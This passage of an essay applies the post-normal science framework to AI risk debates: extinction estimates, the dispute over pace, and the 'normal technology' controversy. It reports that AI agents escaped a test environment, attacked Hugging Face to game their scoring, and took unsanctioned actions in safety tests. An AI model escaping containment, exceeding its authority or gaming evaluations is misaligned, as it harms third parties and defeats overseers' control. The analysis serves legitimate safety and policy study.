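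Gutfraind and Bier's alternative is a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from other fields. For example, engineers build lifts to carry much more than the expected load, so they don't have to predict every use. Other strategies include several independent layers of defence, systems that switch to a safe state when something unexpected happens, and careful testing of prototypes before release. They accept that probabilities become more useful as data accumulate, and may then lead to cheaper protection.

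Their proposal is convincing for ordinary AI products, which it was written for, but harder to apply to extinction. A lift engineer can set a safety margin because she knows roughly how much people weigh. Nobody knows the equivalent load for a system that can outthink its designers, so there is no obvious point at which the defences are strong enough. Deciding whether to add another layer still means comparing its cost with the remaining danger, and that requires at least a rough judgement of probability.

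*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three risk indicators from models of populations and ecosystems. Indicators like these might provide a warning without a probability of extinction, but somebody would still have to judge whether AI systems resemble living populations closely enough for the models to apply.

A developer can and should estimate how often a monitoring system misses a known kind of attack. But for dangers nobody has identified, it is more sensible to build layers of defence and proceed in small steps than to invent a frequency.

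### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Ravetz's "zero-infinity" risks, which combine a near-zero probability with almost unlimited harm, cause trouble for any method that multiplies probability by harm. Whether extinction through AI is one of them depends on its probability, which is disputed. It is one for someone who puts the chance at one in a billion, but for the survey's median respondent, who puts it at 10%, it is a large risk that is unusual only in what it would destroy.

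The "infinity" also depends on what people count. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an average of eight deaths, too few to justify reorganising an industry. At 0.38% the average is about 30 million deaths, and at 10% it is 800 million. The expected loss becomes unmanageable only if people also count practically endless future generations, or refuse to put any limit on the loss. Every precaution then appears to have infinite value, however little it reduces the risk, and the calculation can't help anyone choose between them.

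Comparing precautions with one another avoids part of this problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that one programme costs $10 billion and cuts the risk from 5% to 4%, while another costs $1 billion and cuts it from 5% to 4.8%. The second reduces the risk twice as much per dollar, whatever value people put on survival, because both programmes protect the same thing. But this comparison doesn't show how much to spend in total, which is the decision question 8 is meant to inform.

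Question 8 therefore belongs in the outer zone. Its uncertainty is epistemological, since nobody knows whether any list of steps or dangers includes the important ones. Funtowicz and Ravetz mention "yo-yo risks", substances such as dioxin whose risk experts repeatedly revise up and down, and advise governments to base policy on the uncertainty instead of waiting for a true verdict. The same advice applies to a survey whose median can double in a year. Anyone who publishes an estimate should follow the advice for forecasters in question 3 and state the deadline and any conditions.

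### The dispute over pace

Question 9 became an open dispute in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and game it. On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace.

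Irving thought this was not enough. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, reports that leading researchers also published a joint appeal for politicians to oversee self-improving AI. It also says that the Trump administration was pressing the industry to preserve its technological lead over China.

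Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether a company's rivals would slow down too if it stopped, or overtake it with less careful work. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says that senior people at the companies see themselves as the good side and believe that stopping would make matters worse. They could be wrong about that even if they mean well.

The conflict of purposes would remain even if everyone agreed about the facts. A government that wants to stay ahead of China may accept a risk that a small country with no AI industry would reject. A patient hoping for a cure has more to lose from delay than a healthy person does. Investors want a return, and Axios suggests that planned share sales may increase the pressure to build quickly. Funtowicz and Ravetz would also count future generations among those with a stake, though nobody can ask people not yet born how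 much risk they would accept.

Vermeer argues against shutting AI down, although he thinks extinction is possible. He writes that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits, and that they do care. This argument is mainly a judgement about what people value. It also leaves out intermediate options, such as a two-year delay, which would give up far less of those benefits.

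Technical experts have no special authority over that judgement. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Their knowledge makes them worth listening to about the danger, but it doesn't entitle them to decide how long other people should wait for a medicine. The same applies to researchers who want to go faster.

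### Whether values are "hard" and facts "soft"

In the sea-level rise example, people's value commitments were the hard, or fixed, part of the argument and the science was the soft part. Funtowicz and Ravetz consider this reversal typical of post-normal science. They suggest swapping the diagram's axes in some cases, so that values become the independent variable.

Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI run from 0.38% to 99.99%, so people who want to speed up AI development and people who want to stop it can each cite a respectable source. Under the threshold test for precautions, a more accurate estimate should help, because most people's thresholds probably lie within that range. But nobody knows how to produce one, so each side can keep citing the estimate that supports its position.

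If the claim is right, new evidence should change few minds. The tournament supports it, since the forecasts hardly changed over months of argument. People who agree that the danger is great also act differently. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high, but he stays at the company because he thinks his work directly reduces the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. SMARTmania took both accounts from interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that found its interviewees through its own contacts, so the interviewees aren't a representative sample.

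Other evidence counts against the claim. The attack on Hugging Face intensified the debate within weeks, which would be surprising if facts had become soft. People's values don't determine how many agents took part or how many nuclear warheads exist. Nanda and Ladish may also disagree more about what would work than about values.

The claim is therefore right about long-range forecasts but too broad as a description of all the facts in a post-normal dispute. Records of what has happened remain hard and can change people's minds. Funtowicz and Ravetz also go on to say in the 1993 article that facts and values "cannot be realistically separated" in post-normal science, which would make it difficult to say that one has become harder than the other. For question 9, it is more useful to separate them as far as possible. Each party should say what it hopes to gain, what risk it would accept for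 that, and what evidence would make it change course. Governments could then look for steps that several parties would accept for different reasons, such as a temporary delay with published conditions for ending it.

### Whether the outer zone lends weight to speculation

Calling extinction a post-normal problem could make a speculative idea sound more serious than it is. Bareis and colleagues don't use the diagram to make this point, but their review of 81 papers provides much of the argument for it. They found bold claims with little support and speculative calculations of tipping points. They cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who warns that "if and then" scenarios shorten the conditional. A writer begins with "if AI became uncontrollable" and a few pages later discusses the consequences as though they were no longer hypothetical.

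They argue that this may direct attention, money and laws to imagined futures instead of to the power of large technology companies or the policing of vulnerable groups. They borrow the term "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the actual ones. They want researchers to study how AI is built into society now, since any future would have to grow out of present conditions.

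A question's place on the diagram does not indicate how probable an event is. The axes represent uncertainty and stakes, and a very improbable event can be high on both. Calling question 8 post-normal means that nobody can reliably calculate the answer, which is a criticism of confident predictions of doom as much as of confident dismissals.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, shows how to write about such futures while keeping the claims conditional. He examines whether many separate harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, could worsen one another until they amounted to a catastrophe. He lists his assumptions at the start, including that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change is slow enough for people to follow. He claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve study, and compares this to how NASA examines ways a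 mission could fail without having to prove that it will.

This reply only partly answers the objection. Placing a question in the outer zone also means recommending who should take part and how much attention the issue deserves, and attention is limited. The diagram has no test for excluding foolish questions, so an invented disaster like the one in Pascal's mugging could end up in the same zone as nuclear waste.

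A question therefore needs to pass a plausibility test before anyone places it on the diagram. The person raising it should describe a mechanism, list what would have to be true at each step, and show that no step contradicts what is already known. The bar should be low for a grave danger, as Price argues, but not zero. Extinction through AI passes, since even the sceptical RAND team couldn't rule out one of the three routes it examined. Bareis and colleagues searched for their papers in September 2024, and some of the steps have become less speculative since then. The Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents can leave a test environment and cooperate in an attack that nobody asked for. It didn't show that they could take over a country, and it is weak evidence about whether they could kill everyone.

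## When a placement is disputed or has to change

### Two views of AI as a technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that existing institutions can govern AI much as they have governed electricity and the internet. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Neither side uses Funtowicz and Ravetz's diagram, but their disagreement affects where several of the nine questions fall on it.

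Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI resembles other powerful technologies, whose effects depend on how people and institutions take them up. This differs from Kuhn's meaning. Those effects can be hard to predict, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still raise post-normal problems. They compare accidents with AI to accidents in nuclear power, the industry whose risk studies led to the diagram. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and a reviewer on the legal site Jotwell expects the label to cause "constructive misinterpretation".

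"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a method from the building of products, the decision to use them, and their spread through the economy. Each step has its own speed limit. Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned whole factories around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, people adopt technology more slowly still, because failures are hard to foresee. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting treatment rather than predicting illness.

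Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misalignment. They argue that if a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. They call deception by AI systems "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as secure infrastructure. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

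The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so they can quickly apply them to AI research. In 2025 the group expected this to become a self-improving loop within two to ten years. It accepts that outside controls can contain systems of roughly human ability, but expects them to fail against much more capable ones, just as a good password stops an ordinary criminal but not a national intelligence service.

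The two sides disagree even about how much doctors use AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in the questions and respondents. A larger sample wouldn't close the gap until people agreed on which uses to count.

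### Which questions move

The disagreement matters most for three of the nine questions. The placements in this table are inferences from each side's arguments.

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | The AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| 3. When will AI do AI research without people? | Middle zone: worth measuring, but harm depends on later deployment | Outer zone: the date determines how long people have to prepare |
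| 5. Is a model's misalignment risk low enough for release? | Middle zone: institutions and outside defences can limit the damage from a mistake | Outer zone for very capable models: nobody may be able to undo a mistake |
| 6. Will present methods work on systems more capable than their overseers? | Middle zone: other controls remain if alignment fails | Outer zone: the other controls would fail too |

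Both sides could leave the score on a fixed test (question 1) and the training fix (question 4) in applied science, because they accept that such results can be measured and doubt only how far they apply to real work.

Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project would also agree that the probability of extinction (question 8) and the pace of development (question 9) are post-normal. Narayanan and Kapoor say there are no similar past events or precise models from which to calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe, which is close to Funtowicz and Ravetz's idea of uncertainty that nobody can remove. On pace, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. In May 2026 they added in their newsletter that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it anticipates harm that hasn't happened, burdens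 people who wouldn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal law-making. The AI Futures Project would act on its best guess despite the uncertainty, so the two sides can agree on a question's zone and still disagree about what to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less consistent about question 8 than this suggests. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research may show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But astronomers had an excellent theory of orbits and lacked only data, so their uncertainty was technical. The comparison makes catastrophic misalignment look much closer to applied science than it would be if, as Narayanan and Kapoor remark elsewhere, the models are missing.

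The AI Futures Project objects to the category of "speculative" risk itself. Narayanan and Kapoor count nuclear war as non-speculative, yet forecasters disagree about how likely it is. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group also recalls that in March 2020 some people thought a COVID pandemic too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as well elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. The nuclear example is a good reason to treat "speculative" as a matter of degree. The COVID example is weaker because that alarm turned out to be right, and the group itself mentions a false alarm, the Halley's Comet scare of 1910.

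### The premise that divides them

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI is broadly a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that AI would stop being normal if developers built and deployed such systems within the next decade. They said that alignment is unsolved, that evaluations will often miss misalignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

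Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with *AI 2027* about what limits AI. They think that systems can reach strong AGI only by learning from use in the world, where experiments take time and mistakes hurt people, and that an AI that improves its own design would still face those limits. *AI 2027* argues that once AI automates AI research, progress inside the companies will be fast enough to overcome most outside obstacles. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions will have time to notice failures and respond, which supports placing questions 3, 5 and 6 in the middle zone. Institutions may have no time to respond if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong.

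Little of the evidence so far tests this premise. Both sides thought AI might match expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, so GPT-6 Astra's high scores in September 2026 don't favour either side. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic is more relevant, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. But faster progress on tasks that a computer can mark doesn't show that the same systems can skip slow learning in the real world. A better test would be to give successive models the same unfamiliar job and measure how much workplace experience each needs before it becomes reliable.

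Some objections to the "normal" view don't depend on self-improvement. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) calls AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. If so, even a release of today's systems could be further out on the uncertainty axis than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument from slow adoption also covers fewer questions than their title suggests. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts it for jobs but not for dangers such as cyberattacks. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that they never meant it to cover misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. For misuse, they ask instead whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers. Evidence that offices adopt AI slowly therefore can't show that releasing a dangerous model is a routine decision.

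### How interests affect a placement

A developer benefits if releasing a model looks like a routine technical question, because its own staff can then answer it quickly and outsiders seem to have little to add. A critic of the industry has the opposite incentive, because if the question looks beyond expert judgement, no test result could justify a release and groups like the critic's own would need a say. Neither has to be dishonest, because people tend to notice the doubts that suit them. People may also prefer a reassuring answer. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but the reason for its popularity is not evidence for or against it.

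A precise figure without a clear method is one sign that someone has made a question look more routine than it is. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google didn't define what counted as human intervention, report any check on whether the agents had copied existing code, or release the prompt, the code or the logs. Kapoor and colleagues credit Google for publishing the cost, which many evaluations leave out. But outsiders can't tell from the cost how well agents would build a new piece of software, and they can't check the rest of the claim.

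Other signs are easy to look for. The assessment may discuss sampling error but not whether the test suits its purpose, or it may not mention anyone who would lose if the answer were wrong. The people who set the pass mark may have seen the results before setting it.

The opposite error is to treat a question as if no evidence could bear on it. Critics may do this by refusing to say what would change their minds, disputing even simple counts, or rejecting every attempt to narrow the question. Both sides of the argument over whether AI is a normal technology mostly avoid this error. A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Between April and November 2025, three *AI 2027* authors changed their median dates for strong AGI to two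 to four years later, because of events and improvements to their model.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis. This follows from their claim that impacts will be gradual even if capabilities advance quickly. They name the speed of adoption as a key thing to track. If AI spread rapidly through high-stakes work and they dismissed that too, it would be fair to suspect them of refusing to consider evidence.

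None of these signs proves bias. A company may keep a method secret for security reasons, and a critic may be right that no feasible study would settle a question. The critic can still say which safeguards would reduce the worry. An easy check is to have the developer and the critic each place the question on the diagram, with written reasons, before the test results arrive. If either later changes the placement without pointing to a new uncertainty or to someone else who could lose from the decision, self-interest is a likely explanation.

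### Objections to the diagram

Funtowicz and Ravetz call their diagrams a "heuristic tool" to help choose a problem-solving strategy. This is a good reply to some objections but not to others.

One objection is that the diagram has no scale. Each axis has three intervals and no units, so two careful people can put a release decision in different zones and neither can prove the other wrong. The diagram can still be useful without numbers, just as a family doctor can decide when to call a specialist without a numerical scale of difficulty. The lack of a scale causes more trouble at the boundaries, where a small difference in judgement can determine whether outsiders help to assess the evidence. It would be better to make the response gradual than to add finer divisions, which people would also argue about. For a release near the boundary, a developer could bring in an outside reviewer and invite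 public comments without waiting for a full public inquiry.

The axes also affect each other. People with a lot to lose have a reason to pay for research that looks for doubts, so high stakes can make a question seem more uncertain than it otherwise would. Funtowicz and Ravetz accept that the axes interact and treat this as a feature of the diagram, which is fair as a description of real disputes. But a company could exploit it by funding doubts about a danger until the question looked post-normal, then arguing that the science was too unsettled for regulation. An assessor should ask whether people with nothing at stake share the doubt and whether it could change the decision. Even if the science were unsettled, the company's conclusion wouldn't follow. Funtowicz and Ravetz say of sea-level rise that waiting for all the facts would be imprudent.

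The hardest objection to answer is that drawing the boundary is itself a value judgement. Whoever decides how much conflict counts as "high" also decides who gets a say. Calling the diagram a heuristic doesn't answer this, because people can use a heuristic to exclude others as effectively as they can use a law. Funtowicz and Ravetz would probably accept the objection. They write that the definition of problems is never completely free of politics, and they expect open debate to keep the politics from being one-sided or hidden. But taking part in debate takes time and money, and they admit that most extended peer communities in 1993 worked in isolation, without regular funding and with little training. Whether a question gets reconsidered may therefore depend more on a group's funding than on the strength of its case.

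Deciding who should do the placing is also a problem. Experts working alone can keep every question routine, but if anyone can move a question outward simply by objecting, every question ends up post-normal, because the objection itself shows that people want different things. A workable compromise is for experts to publish a provisional placement with their reasons. Anyone could then reopen it by naming a doubt that might change the decision, or people the experts overlooked who would lose from it. Somebody would still have to make a value judgement about whether the objection was good enough, but others could see and dispute that judgement.

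### Lead in petrol and dioxin

Funtowicz and Ravetz say people should read the diagram dynamically. An issue often begins in confusion, and debate then clarifies the positions and prompts new research. As applied science supplies more facts, professional consultants can do better work.

Funtowicz and Ravetz give lead in petrol as an example of a dispute that ended. People eventually agreed that the danger to public health was unacceptable, even though the environmental and medical evidence was still not conclusive. The question became easier to settle because the parties agreed on what to do.

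Dioxin, their "yo-yo" risk, was harder to settle, partly because another precise count in the rat experiment Douglas describes couldn't show which growths were tumours or whether any dose was safe. New data can therefore move a question back and forth without bringing it closer to applied science.

### AI agents that exceed their authority

For years, people argued mainly from theory about whether AI agents would act outside their authority in real systems. One side reasoned that an agent pursuing a goal would try to get around any restriction in its way. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such a system would fail in less important settings before anyone gave it much power.

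By late 2026 there were cases to count. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Another case was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which investigators estimated that OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

A single well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, so there is now little uncertainty about *whether* agents do this. Any competent investigator with the full records should reach the same answer.

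It is harder to say how often they do it. Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval from about 4.5% to 14% if the runs were independent. More runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how well the test represents ordinary use, so the remaining doubt is methodological.

The attack on Hugging Face is even less useful for estimating how often such attacks happen. About 700 of the 1,200 agents (58%) took part. The standard margin of error for that percentage, three points either way, assumes that each agent acted independently, but these agents were in contact, so one agent's decision may have influenced hundreds of others. The episode is therefore closer to one observation than to 1,200.

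People also disagree about why it happened. Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes two opposing accounts. In one, the agents formed an early machine civilisation, with institutions and a primitive culture. In the other, this was an ordinary security failure, with poorly isolated software, excessive privileges and an irresponsible test. The two accounts are partly compatible, because weak isolation can explain how the agents reached another company's systems but not why so many of them joined in.

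The evidence about causes is hard to examine. Ingram reports that METR's team spent a week at OpenAI and needed other AI agents to analyse the attack because there was so much material. MINT Research says the review covered about 1,300 very long transcripts. The agents doing the analysis repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence, and major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The explanation could therefore change again, much as expert opinion on dioxin did.

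Meanwhile the stakes rose, because an outside company had suffered an attack and the episode became part of the dispute over slowing frontier development. OpenAI now has a reason to emphasise faults in the test, which it can fix, while people who want a slowdown have a reason to emphasise how well the agents cooperated. The question of what the agents did has moved towards applied science, but the larger question of how much authority to give such agents has moved up the decision-stakes axis. On the looser reading of the 1993 rule, high stakes alone are enough to keep that larger question post-normal.

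The attack doesn't settle the argument about normal technology either. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that the failure appeared during a test, and that better isolation and narrower permissions are ordinary security measures. Their critics could reply that the argument from gradual trust assumes early failures will be small, and that the test didn't contain this one. Neither point shows whether self-improving AI could overcome the limits the outside world imposes.

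People can act before they agree on the causes, as they did with lead in petrol. In the joint Asterisk article, both sides had already opposed giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems and wanted the public to learn of safety incidents quickly. Someone who accepts either account of the July attack could support stronger isolation and give investigators complete records from the start. Developers could also repeat the count of unsanctioned actions for each major model, using the same tasks and permissions. Each result should include the date and the model's name, because the rate could rise or fall with the next release.
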